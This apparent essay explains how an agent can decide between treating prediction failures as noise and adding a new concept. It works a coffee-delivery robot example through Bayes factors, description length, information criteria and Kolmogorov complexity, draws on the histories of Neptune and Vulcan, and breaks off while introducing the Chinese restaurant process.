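# Deciding when an agent should enlarge its ontology and when it should treat surprises as noise

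## The choice between noise and a missing concept

An agent, whether a person, a scientific community or a machine, predicts the world using a limited stock of variables, categories and kinds of rule, which philosophers and computer scientists call its ontology. When a prediction fails, the cause may be chance, a mistaken belief that the agent can correct in its existing terms, or a regularity that those terms cannot express. Enlarging the ontology means adding the missing variable, category or kind of rule. Statisticians treat the decision of when to do this as a choice between models, while philosophers of science ask when an anomaly should change a theory.

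A household robot makes a simple case. It has brought its owner coffee 40 times, and the owner has refused 10 times. Sorted by time of day, the record looks like this:

| | Accepted | Refused | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Earlier in the day | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The robot's model contains only the owner's refusal rate and has no concept of time of day. A person who saw the table would guess at once that the owner avoids coffee in the evening. The robot cannot draw up the table, because the rows divide the deliveries by time of day. It has only the totals, 10 refusals in 40 deliveries, and a rate of one in four fits those better than any other single rate.

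### Four responses to a failed prediction

Suppose the owner turns down another cup of coffee at nine in the evening. The robot can ignore the refusal as noise, meaning variation that no concept it could feasibly use would help to predict. It can store an exception, such as "no coffee on 3 March", which does not affect its predictions for 4 March. It can update its beliefs within the current ontology, by slightly raising its estimate of the refusal rate or concluding that the rate has changed since last month. Or it can enlarge the ontology with a variable for time of day and keep two refusal rates instead of one.

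Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, built a small artificial world in which a failed prediction has four possible causes. The learner sees sixteen numbered positions, each with one of two labels. Its ordinary rules are thresholds, which give label 1 to every position from some point upward. Chance flips 8 percent of the labels it observes. A prediction can fail because of such a flip, because one or two positions have a permanently inverted label, because the threshold has moved, or because the true rule is outside the learner's current family, an interval that stops short of the top of the range. In one history, a threshold at position 4 fits everything except two labels observed at position 15, and the learner has never seen position 16. An exact calculation gives the interval rule a probability of 0.71 and a permanent exception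 at 15 a probability of 0.21. An interval ending at 14 and an exception at 15 fit the past equally well, but only the exception predicts label 1 at position 16.

The same is true in the coffee example. Storing the eight evening refusals as exceptions reproduces them perfectly but gives the robot no forecast for the next evening. Two rates fit the record less exactly, but the robot can use them to forecast every future evening. Much of the difference between the responses lies in cases the agent has not met yet, so a good fit to the record is not enough to choose between them.

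### Surprise and entropy

An obvious rule would be to enlarge the ontology whenever something surprising happens. Information theory gives surprise an exact definition: if the agent gave probability $p$ to what it then observed, the surprise is

$$S = -\log p.$$

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a robot estimates the refusal rate at one quarter, each refusal gives 2 bits of surprise and each acceptance gives 0.415 bits.

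Now let the model be exactly right, so that outcomes $x$ really do occur with the probabilities $p(x)$ that the model gives them. The average surprise is then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)] = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) = H(p),$$

which is the entropy of the process. For an owner who refuses one cup in four at random, it comes to ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.811 bits per delivery. No amount of learning brings it lower. A perfect model of this owner would still run into a 2-bit surprise at every fourth delivery or so, for ever.

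*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. There is nothing left to learn about the board, yet every throw counts as a large surprise because it lands on a spot that had a tiny probability.

A wrong model does increase average surprise. If the world follows $p$ and the agent predicts with $q$, its average surprise is $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions are from the truth. The agent sees only the sum. If the owner's true refusal rates are the ones in the table, two in three in the evening and one in fourteen earlier, then 0.535 of the robot's 0.811 bits per delivery are irreducible and 0.276 come from having no concept of evening. If the owner instead refuses at random, regardless of the time, all 0.811 are irreducible. The robot's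 total surprise over the 40 deliveries is about 32.5 bits in both cases, because a single-rate model gives every refusal the same probability whenever it occurs.

Wang and colleagues review several attempts to repair the measure. One subtracts the smallest surprise that any outcome could have produced. This correctly gives the dartboard a surprise of zero, but they object that finding the minimum would require an omniscient oracle. Another, Bayesian surprise, measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. It shrinks as data accumulate, because a single observation barely changes a well-informed agent's beliefs. For example, they argue that the J particle's unusually long life would barely have shifted physicists' estimates of particle lifetimes. Bayesian surprise also measures only changes in belief among hypotheses the agent already holds, which do not include a missing concept.

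The agent needs evidence about how its failures are arranged. Li and colleagues argue that a single extreme observation can be very surprising yet carry little evidence of missing structure, while small deviations that recur systematically add up to a strong case. They call this accumulated evidence structural evidence. It grows when the residuals, whatever the current model leaves unexplained, follow a pattern that the current ontology cannot express.

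### Why updating cannot add a concept

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising beliefs, and it might seem able to make the choice by itself. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If the prior probability $P(H)$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) show in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this problem can arise even when a prior seems to allow for every possibility. Suppose an agent spreads its prior evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, from none to all. Each exact proportion, including 100 percent, then has probability zero, so even after seeing a million ravens, all black, the agent remains certain that some raven is not black. It does come to believe that the proportion is very close to 100 percent. The coffee robot cannot make a similar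 approximation, because no single refusal rate comes close to "often in the evening, seldom before".

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them is true. Li and colleagues use a stricter version that can be written down. Let $p^*$ be the true process, $z_{\le t}$ the first $t$ observations and $\mathcal{F}_0$ the agent's current family of hypotheses. The family is misspecified if

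$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p^*(z_{\le t}) - \sup_{h\in\mathcal{F}_0}\log p_h(z_{\le t})\Big] > 0.$$

Even the best hypothesis in the family, chosen with hindsight, keeps losing a fixed amount of predictive score per observation. This loss depends on both the family and the world, and the agent never observes it directly.

A misspecified agent also does not grow doubtful as data come in. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if those hypotheses are wrong. The robot's beliefs therefore concentrate on a refusal rate of one quarter. If it starts from an even prior, its uncertainty about the rate is about 7 percentage points after 40 deliveries and 0.7 points after 4,000 deliveries in the same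 proportions. It still expects the owner to accept three evening cups in four, when the owner accepts one in three.

Misspecification alone is not enough reason for an agent to enlarge its ontology. Statistical models are inevitably approximations, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) remark in *The Bayesian Way*, so nearly every agent is misspecified nearly all the time. The decision should depend on whether the discrepancy between model and data has a pattern that the agent could capture by adding a concept it has the resources to use.

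### Two errors and three planets

An agent can mistake chance for a missing concept or dismiss a real pattern as chance, and reducing the risk of one error generally increases the risk of the other. Suppose the robot tests 20 irrelevant yes-or-no variables, such as rain, the colour of the mug and whether the radio was on, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking relevant. If the variables are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the test, and the robot might then start withholding coffee on rainy days. If it instead dismisses a real pattern, it will keep carrying unwanted coffee upstairs every night.

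Astronomers have made both mistakes, or something close to them. A well-documented case of dismissing data as noise preceded the discovery of Neptune. In 1820 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard was computing tables for the motion of Uranus. He had forty years of regular observations and nineteen older ones, made between 1690 and 1771 by astronomers who had taken the planet for a star. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, no orbit would fit both sets, and Bouvard threw out the old observations as inaccurate. *Recherches sur les mouvements de la planète Herschel (dite Uranus)*, published by Urbain Le Verrier in 1846, quotes Bouvard as leaving it to the future to show whether the old observations were really at fault or whether some "foreign and unperceived action" had disturbed the planet. Le Verrier thought the dismissal implausible, because the old observers were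 less exact than modern ones but could hardly have made errors as large as the tables implied. By 1845 the tables no longer matched the new observations either.

Le Verrier's answer was an unseen planet. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given. Le Verrier was right to add a planet even though his estimates of its mass and distance were wrong. Batygin, Adams and colleagues (2019) note in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* that he made it about twice as heavy as it is and put it at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the true figure is 30.

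Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, sets out why the residuals of Uranus justified a planet. Let $y$ be the list of residuals, $g$ the pattern that a planet in a given place would produce, and $\sigma$ the size of the measurement noise. The Bayes factor, the probability of the data if the planet exists divided by their probability if it does not, is

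$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{z^2}{2}\right), \qquad z^2 = \frac{(g^{\mathsf T}y)^2}{\sigma^2\, g^{\mathsf T}g}.$$

Here $z^2$ measures how well the residuals line up with the predicted pattern $g$, and $\lambda$ measures how large an effect the planet might have, relative to the noise, as judged before seeing the data. The square root lowers the odds of a planet to account for its unknown mass. If $\lambda = 100$, pure noise gives a $z^2$ of about 1 and odds of roughly six to one against the planet, while a $z^2$ of 25 gives odds of about 24,000 to one in favour. Residuals that do not line up with $g$ add nothing to $z^2$, however large they are. But nobody can evaluate the formula until someone has thought of a planet and calculated the pattern $g$ it would produce.

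Small discrepancies seemed to remain between the predicted and observed orbits of the outer planets, and the American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed them to a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses. The search for it led to the discovery of Pluto in 1930, but Pluto has only about 1/3,200 of the mass Lowell's explanation required. Batygin and colleagues report that the discrepancies vanished when astronomers revised Neptune's mass by 0.5 percent after Voyager 2 flew past the planet. The right response was to correct a number already in the model.

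Mercury is the more awkward case. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun advances by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Costa puts the measurement uncertainty at about half an arcsecond, so noise could not explain the discrepancy. In 1859 Le Verrier tried what had worked before and proposed a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. No such planet exists. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable parameters.

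In Costa's calculation, the Vulcan hypothesis gives the observed figure a probability density of about 0.002 if the failed searches are ignored, which is low but not low enough to rule it out. Including the searches lowers the density to about 10⁻¹⁸, against 0.8 for relativity. These values depend on how imprecise the searches are assumed to have been. Doubling Costa's assumed imprecision from 5 to 10 arcseconds cuts relativity's advantage to about two million to one, still more than enough to favor relativity.

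Le Verrier could do none of this, because he had no theory of relativity to compare Vulcan with. He correctly judged that something was missing, but he knew how to make only one kind of addition. Neptune and Vulcan each added a body to an otherwise unchanged theory, whereas explaining Mercury's orbit required a new family of laws. Astronomers had already considered changing the law of gravity, but for Uranus rather than Mercury. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) recounts that Friedrich Bessel proposed a departure from Newton's inverse-square law in the 1820s to explain Uranus, and that experiments had ruled the idea out by the 1840s. An agent can therefore have strong evidence that its current ontology fails and still have no idea what to add.

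### The ideal learner and the bounded one

A learner would never have to choose between noise and a missing concept if it used the prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. That prior gives some positive probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. This is possible because programs, unlike real numbers, can be put in a numbered list, and an infinite list of positive weights such as ½, ¼, ⅛ can add up to one. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that under such a universal prior, "all ravens are black" starts with a probability above zero, so evidence can raise it.

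For this learner, "the owner refuses one cup in four at random" and "the owner refuses mostly in the evening" are two hypotheses on the same list. It treats noise and structure the same way, shifting weight between the two hypotheses after each delivery. The learner never adds a concept, because every computable concept was there from the start. It could still be misspecified in a world that follows no computable law, although Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any uncomputable probability has computable ones arbitrarily close to it.

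No machine can run this procedure, because the full mixture of hypotheses is uncomputable. Even crude approximations take a lot of computation, so a real agent works with a small subset that someone picked in advance. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, observes that a strict Bayesian must fix the class of hypotheses before seeing any data, and that scientists seldom work that way. They look at the residuals and then think of new hypotheses. A bounded agent that does the same is doing something that Bayes' rule, applied to its old hypotheses, doesn't cover, and every concept it considers takes computation it could have used elsewhere. It needs some other ground for deciding whether 8 refusals in 12 evenings justify a new variable.

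## Scoring a larger model by probability and description length

Suppose someone gives the robot a second model, with one refusal rate for evenings and another for the rest of the day. The robot's own model is the special case in which the two rates are equal, so the larger model can never fit the record worse when its rates are chosen to fit best. With rates of 2/3 for evenings and 1/14 for the rest of the day, it gives the record about 2,100 times the probability that the smaller model gives it with a rate of 1/4.

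This comparison is useless as a test because almost any variable would pass it. If the robot split its deliveries by mug colour, the refusal rates for the two groups would rarely be exactly equal, so two rates would fit slightly better than one. A useful score has to penalize the larger model for its extra parameters. Statisticians set that penalty either by averaging probabilities or by counting bits, and the two methods give nearly the same result.

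### Averaging over the possible rates

A Bayesian scores a model by its average fit over all its settings. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, express this average as an integral, which in shorter notation is

$$p(D\mid M)=\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $\theta$ is the adjustable numbers of the model $M$, $L(\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives the data at a particular setting, and $\pi(\theta)$ is the weight of that setting before the data came in. The result is the marginal likelihood of the model, and the ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor.

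Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, work out the integral for $n$ yes-or-no outcomes, $k$ of them yes, when every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand:

$$p(D\mid M)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}} .$$

A uniform prior makes each of the $n+1$ possible counts equally likely, and a count of $k$ can occur in $\binom{n}{k}$ equally likely orders, so a particular record has probability $1/\left[(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\right]$. Under the single-rate model, the robot's record has probability 1/(41 × 847,660,528), or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. Under the two-rate model, the evenings and the other deliveries are scored separately, and the record has probability 1/(13 × 495) × 1/(29 × 378), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The Bayes factor for splitting by time of day is the ratio of these probabilities, 493.

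Averaging has cut the larger model's advantage from 2,100 to 493. The single-rate model scores about a sixth of its best fit, because many of the rates it allows are far from 1/4. The two-rate model scores only a twenty-fifth of its best fit, because it spreads its weight over every pair of rates, including pairs in which the owner refuses coffee all morning and drinks it all night. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain that the penalty arises because a model's probabilities for all possible records must add up to one. A model that could have fit many other records therefore has less probability left for the one that occurred.

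The penalty can reverse the result. If the ten refusals had fallen evenly, with 3 in 12 evening deliveries and 7 in 28 others, the odds would have been 2.8 to one against the split, rising to only about 27 to one after 4,000 deliveries in the same proportions. If 4,000 deliveries followed the pattern in the actual record, the odds in favour of the split would be a number with more than 300 digits. The odds for a real distinction grow exponentially with the number of observations, while the odds against an empty one grow roughly with its square root.

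The choice of prior also matters, though only slightly here. Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, raises the Bayes factor from 493 to 556. A refusal rate must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how widely its prior can spread, but the possible effect of an unseen planet has no such limit. In Costa's formula for Neptune, letting $\lambda$ grow indefinitely drives the odds of a planet to zero whatever the residuals are, an effect known as Bartlett's paradox. An agent that spreads its prior too widely over a new concept's possible effects can therefore reject the concept regardless of the evidence.

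### The same comparison in bits

An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome to which it gives probability $p$, so surprise is also a length. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. In its oldest form, the two-part code, a sender first states the model and then the data with the model's help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

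$$L(x)=\min_{H}\;\big[\,L(H)-\log_2 P(x\mid H)\,\big].$$

If the robot reports the 40 outcomes to someone who already knows when each delivery took place, the outcomes take 32.5 bits with one rate and 21.4 with two, a saving of 11.0. But the robot must also state the second rate. Because $n$ observations fix a rate only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, extra decimal places would add bits without making the rate meaningfully more accurate. Stating the rate to that precision takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, or 2.7 bits for 40 deliveries, which leaves a net saving of 8.4.

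The logarithm of the Bayes factor, $\log_2 493$, is 8.9 bits. The half-bit difference arises because $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ ignores constants that matter in small samples. Boullé and colleagues describe a code that removes this difference. The code encodes the number of refusals, then which of the possible orders occurred, and its length is exactly minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood under a uniform prior. It needs 35.0 bits with one rate and 26.1 with two, a saving of 8.9 bits. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, give the general relation that the logarithm of a Bayes factor is the difference between two code lengths.

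Refined versions of MDL dispense with the separate statement of the rate. The normalised maximum likelihood code, or NML, starts from the best fit the model can achieve on each possible record and divides by the sum of those best fits over all records. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, gives the length as

$$L_{\text{NML}}(x)=-\log P_{\hat\theta(x)}(x)+\log\sum_{u}P_{\hat\theta(u)}(u),$$

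where $\hat\theta(x)$ is the best-fitting setting for record $x$ and the sum runs over every record $u$ that could have occurred. The second term measures how many different records the model can fit well. For the coffee data it comes to 3.1 bits with one rate and 5.2 with two. The second rate therefore costs 2.1 bits, and the net saving is again 8.9.

The number of parameters can be a poor measure of this flexibility. Cueva simulated choices between gambles from two economic theories, each with two adjustable parameters. In expected utility theory, as Cueva set it up, both parameters bend the same curve, so the theory can produce only a narrow range of behaviour. Dual theory uses one parameter for the curvature of its probability weights and the other for their height, and can fit a much wider range. When expected utility theory generated the data, criteria that penalize the number of parameters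 identified it in 48 percent of 10,000 simulated datasets, no better than chance. NML identified it in 99 percent. An agent weighing two candidate concepts should therefore compare the range of records each could have fitted, even if both add one parameter to the model.

### Paying for the search

All these calculations assumed that somebody had proposed time of day. If the robot found it by searching a list of candidate variables, the score must also allow for lucky fits. Grünwald and Roos build the correction into the score by adding the cost of saying which model is in use:

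$$-\log_2\pi(\gamma)-\log_2\bar p_\gamma(x),$$

where $\pi(\gamma)$ is the weight that model $\gamma$ had before the data and $\bar p_\gamma(x)$ is the probability it gives the record after paying for its parameters. With 64 equally weighted candidates, naming one takes 6 bits, and with 1,024 it takes 10.

| | 64 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bits saved on the outcomes | 11.0 | 11.0 |
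| Cost of the second rate | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cost of naming the distinction | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Net result | gain of 2.4 | loss of 1.6 |
| Bayes factor × prior odds | 493/64 = 7.7 | 493/1,024 = 0.48 |

The last row shows the same verdicts in Bayesian terms. The owner's behaviour is the same in both columns, but the robot starts with different odds for time of day. The record raises odds of 1 to 64 to nearly 8 to 1 in favour, but it raises odds of 1 to 1,024 only to about 2 to 1 against.

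The penalty reflects the risk that an irrelevant distinction will fit the data by chance, which grows with the number of distinctions tried. If ten refusals fell at random among 40 deliveries, the chance that at least eight would fall on the twelve evening deliveries is about 1 in 4,400. If the robot tries 64 independent, irrelevant distinctions that each mark twelve deliveries, the chance that at least one does as well as "evening" is 1.4 percent. With 1,024 such distinctions, the chance is 21 percent.

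The search adds a fixed number of bits to the description length, while the split saves more bits on the outcomes as deliveries accumulate. At 0.276 bits per delivery, seven more deliveries in the same proportions would make the split the better choice in the 1,024-candidate comparison. If the robot can wait a week, collecting more data would be more useful than trying to settle how many candidates to count.

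With a short record, though, the list of variables can decide the matter, and the data don't determine how long that list should be. The 6-bit figure applies only if "evening" was already on the list. A robot with only a clock would also have to specify the hour at which evening begins. Choosing among 24 hours would add 4.6 bits and turn the gain of 2.4 into a loss of 2.2. Combinations need longer names than single variables. There are 2,016 pairs of 64 variables, so "raining and after dark" takes 11 bits to name. But the variables need not be weighted equally. A robot that had served other households could reasonably use that experience to set the lengths of the names, giving time of day a 3-bit name and the colour of the mug a 12-bit one.

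### What BIC, AIC and cross-validation aim at

Many statisticians avoid the integral by using a formula that needs only the best fit $\hat L$, the number of parameters $k$ and the number of observations $n$. The two best known are the Bayesian information criterion and the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln\hat L+k\ln n,\qquad \text{AIC}=-2\ln\hat L+2k .$$

A lower score is better. Polson and Sokolov derive BIC from the marginal likelihood by approximating the integral around its peak and dropping the terms that do not grow with the amount of data. Half of BIC, converted into bits, is the length of the two-part code that uses $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per parameter. AIC instead estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data. Halved and converted the same way, it adds 1.44 bits per parameter, regardless of $n$.

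Cross-validation measures prediction more directly, by hiding part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and scoring it on the hidden part. In the leave-one-out version, the robot predicts each delivery from the other 39. Its total surprise is 34.0 bits with one rate and 25.1 with two. The methods agree closely about the coffee:

| Score | Advantage of two rates, in bits |
|---|---|
| AIC | 9.6 |
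| Bayes factor, uniform priors | 8.9 |
| NML | 8.9 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 8.9 |
| BIC | 8.4 |

All of these advantages are large enough to offset a name for the new concept if the name takes 6 bits, but not if it takes 10. For this record, the choice among standard criteria matters less than the number of concepts the robot might have tried.

AIC and BIC differ more as data accumulate. In large samples, AIC adds an irrelevant yes-or-no variable about 16 percent of the time, and more data do not reduce that figure. BIC makes the same mistake about 5 percent of the time with 40 observations and 0.4 percent with 4,000. A criterion is consistent if its chance of picking the true model approaches one as the sample grows. *A Prediction Divergence Criterion for Model Selection* (2015) notes that BIC, unlike AIC, is consistent when the true model is finite, but that consistent criteria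 tend to choose models that are too small when data are scarce.

Despite its weakness, AIC can predict better than BIC. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) reports that in many cases AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation approach the true distribution at the best possible rate, while BIC, Bayes factors and MDL can lag by a factor that grows with $\log n$. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites a 2005 proof by Yang that, in regression problems, no procedure can be consistent and also achieve the best worst-case rate of prediction error. According to *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), cross-validation behaves like AIC when the held-out data is a vanishing fraction of the data used for fitting, and like BIC when the held-out data is overwhelmingly larger.

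The robot's choice of criterion depends on how it will use the concept. If it only needs to guess tomorrow's answer, a useless variable does little harm, because the two estimated rates will be almost equal. If it will reuse "evening" to plan meals, set the lights and explain itself to the owner, a spurious distinction will keep causing problems, so a consistent criterion makes more sense. Consistency assumes that one of the candidate models is true, however, and *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) notes that BIC can lose it when the models are misspecified.

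### Why exceptions cost more than rules

Description length also determines when to store an anomaly as an exception. Naming one delivery out of 40 takes 5.3 bits, naming two takes 9.6, and naming eight takes 26.2. Adding a yes-or-no variable from a list of 64 takes a one-time 8.7 bits, 6 for its name and 2.7 for the extra rate. Even if the variable would explain the anomalies perfectly, storing a single anomaly as an exception takes fewer bits than adding the variable, but with two anomalies, adding the variable takes fewer.

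The owner's evening refusals are not perfectly regular, so a fair comparison must count the bits in each complete description. Treating every refusal as noise around one rate takes 35 bits for the outcomes and the rate. Listing the eight evening refusals as exceptions and applying one rate to the rest takes 45 bits, including a few for the length of the list. Using separate rates for evenings and other times takes 33 bits, including the 6-bit name. After 400 deliveries in the same proportions, the totals would be 329, 405 and 229 bits, respectively. The list grows with every evening refusal, while the two-rate rule needs only slightly more precise rates. Finzi and colleagues make the general point that a two-part code can store a repeating pattern once, in the model, instead of repeating it in the data.

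### Kolmogorov's line between structure and noise

These codes depend on a given statistical model and list of variables. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov looked for a way to separate structure from noise without either. His measure of complexity, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string $x$. This measure alone does not separate the two. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out that $K(x)$ mixes meaningful structure with irreducible randomness, so a long string of coin tosses scores higher than an intricate machine with a short blueprint.

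In the 1970s Kolmogorov proposed explaining a string in two steps. The first describes a finite set $S$ that contains $x$, and the second says which member of the set $x$ is, which takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. The set carries the structure, and the position within it counts as noise. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) defines the structure function as the smallest amount of noise achievable when the description of the set may take at most $\alpha$ bits:

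$$h_x(\alpha)=\min\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\; K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

The coffee record gives a rough picture of the function. Ignore the constants that depend on the programming language, let the delivery times be known, and again let "evening" have a 6-bit name:

| Set containing the record | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 40 deliveries | 0 | 40 | 40 |
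| Records with 10 refusals | 5.36 | 29.66 | 35.02 |
| Records with 8 evening refusals and 2 others | 14.56 | 17.51 | 32.07 |
| This record alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Going from the second row to the third adds 9.2 bits to the model and removes 12.1 bits of noise. If no further regularity exists, each bit added to the model after that removes at most one bit of noise, so the agent is only moving noise into its model. The third set would then be a sufficient statistic in Kolmogorov's sense, meaning that the model and the remaining noise together take no more bits than the shortest description of the record. The list of exceptions falls between the third row and the last.

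If any set can serve as a model, some sets achieve the shortest total description by encoding facts about the whole space of programs, such as how many strings have low complexity, and no one could find these sets from the data. *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026) describes a restriction due to Nikolai Vereshchagin, under which a model must come from a procedure that assigns a set to every string. A hypothesis is then a way of sorting all possible records into classes. For the robot, the hypothesis is "count refusals separately by evening", the class is "8 and 2", and the noise is which deliveries within each group the owner refused.

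No program can calculate the structure function, because none can calculate $K$. The neglected constants also matter in small samples, where they can easily exceed the 2 or 3 bits that separate the models of the coffee record. Kolmogorov's theory therefore explains what the division means in the long run but can't be used to choose between these models. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) keeps the shape of the function and replaces $K(S)$ with a complexity measure that a computer can evaluate.

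Finzi and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov's definition is wrong for real learners because it assumes unlimited computation. They consider only programs that run within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected length of the data when encoded with it. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure available to the learner, and the remaining bits are noise for that learner. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom number generator comes from a short program and a short seed, so it has very little randomness by Kolmogorov's measure. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner limited to polynomial time, the output is almost entirely noise, with practically no structure to learn. Two agents with the same data but different computing power can therefore both be right when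 one treats a surprise as noise and the other adds a concept.

### A fixed price for a new dimension

The scores discussed so far rank concepts that somebody has already listed. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, tries to derive the new concept from the residuals. The paper, from December 2025, represents each experience as a vector $u$ and the agent's ontology as a subspace $C$, made up of everything the agent can express by combining its existing directions. The residual $r$ is the part of $u$ that sticks out of that subspace. The agent minimises

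$$L(C;D)=\sum_{u\in D}\ell\big(\lVert u-\Pi_C u\rVert^2\big)+\lambda\dim(C),$$

where $\Pi_C u$ is the closest point to $u$ within the subspace, $\ell$ is a loss that never falls as the error grows, and $\lambda$ is a fixed price per dimension.

Let $W$ be the span of the residuals, meaning all the directions that can be built from them. Amornbunchornvej proves that a new direction at right angles to $W$ is never worth adding. It leaves every residual as it was and costs $\lambda$. The theorem also states that any acceptable enlargement can be trimmed to one that lies wholly inside $W$ and scores at least as well. If the loss is simply the squared error, a new direction $v$ of unit length passes exactly when

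$$\sum_{u\in D}\langle r(u),v\rangle^2>\lambda .$$

The best candidate is the direction along which the squared residuals add up to the most.

In the paper's small example, an agent can express only the first of two coordinates and has two experiences, (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals are (0, 4) and (0, 2), so the only direction to add is the second coordinate. Adding it removes a loss of 16 + 4 = 20. The agent enlarges its ontology if $\lambda$ is 19 but not if it is 21.

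The theory does not specify what $\lambda$ should be. If the agent measures the second coordinate in units twice as large, the residuals become 2 and 1 and the loss removed falls to 5. An agent with $\lambda=10$ then rejects a concept it would have accepted in the old units. Amornbunchornvej acknowledges that the result depends on how experience is encoded. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* relates a complexity penalty like $\lambda$ to a budget for total complexity, but someone still has to choose the budget.

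A more serious problem is that noise alone can eventually justify a new dimension. Suppose the residuals are pure measurement error, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. After $n$ experiences, the squared residuals along any direction add up to about $n\sigma^2$, which passes $\lambda$ once $n$ exceeds $\lambda/\sigma^2$. With $\lambda=20$ and $\sigma=1$, this takes about 20 experiences. Restricting the search to $W$ does not prevent this, because random errors soon point in every direction. Amornbunchornvej's claim that unstructured failures do not lead to new concepts therefore holds only while $n$ is small compared with $\lambda/\sigma^2$.

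This happens because a new dimension lets the agent record where each of the $n$ experiences lies along it, but the formula doesn't count the bits needed to encode those positions. A two-part code would have to transmit them, so its penalty would grow with $n$.

The same omission affects the paper's account of imagination. In one example, a real experience leaves a squared residual of 4, too little for the new dimension to pass when $\lambda$ is between 4 and 12. The agent then imagines two more copies of the experience, which raises the total to 12, and the dimension passes. Amornbunchornvej presents this as a legitimate way for simulation to affect learning. But the copies add no information to the original, and a Bayesian who counted them as further evidence would be making an elementary mistake. With 251 copies, counting the original, the dimension would pass even if $\lambda$ were 1,000.

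The theory also assumes that every added direction carries the same penalty $\lambda$. Suppose the 40 outcomes in the coffee record form one vector, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance, and the robot's ontology contains only the constant direction, which stands for a single rate. The total squared residual is 7.5. Adding "evening" as a direction removes 2.98 of it, while adding the residual vector itself removes all 7.5 for the same penalty. That vector only records which deliveries the owner refused, so the new concept that scores best under the theory is a memorised record.

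The theorem's conditions exclude "evening" because it is oblique to the residual vector, neither parallel nor perpendicular to it. This exclusion would be harmless if all directions were equally easy to describe, because the part of an oblique direction that lies within $W$, scaled to unit length, always removes at least as much loss as the direction itself. But "evening" has a 6-bit name, while the residual vector takes about 35 bits to write down. When the score includes the length of each direction's description, the robot has a reason to prefer "evening", even though it removes less error.

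## Models that leave room for unlimited new categories

A robot that scores models one at a time has to choose when to compare them and which candidates to include. It could instead start with a single model that has infinitely many categories, nearly all of them unused, and use Bayes' rule to infer how many the data support. Statisticians call the prior in such a model nonparametric. Every number of categories has some probability from the start, so starting to use a new one is an ordinary step of inference, the same in principle as revising a refusal rate.

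### The Chinese restaurant process

The best-known prior of this kind takes its name from a picture. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, describe a restaurant with infinitely many tables, an image that the probabilists Pitman and Dubins took from the seemingly endless seating of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. Customers stand for observations and tables for categories. The first customer sits at the first table. Once $n$ customers have sat down, $m_k$ of them at table $k$, the next one chooses as follows:

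$$P(\text{join table }k)=\frac{m_k}{n+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{start a new table})=\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

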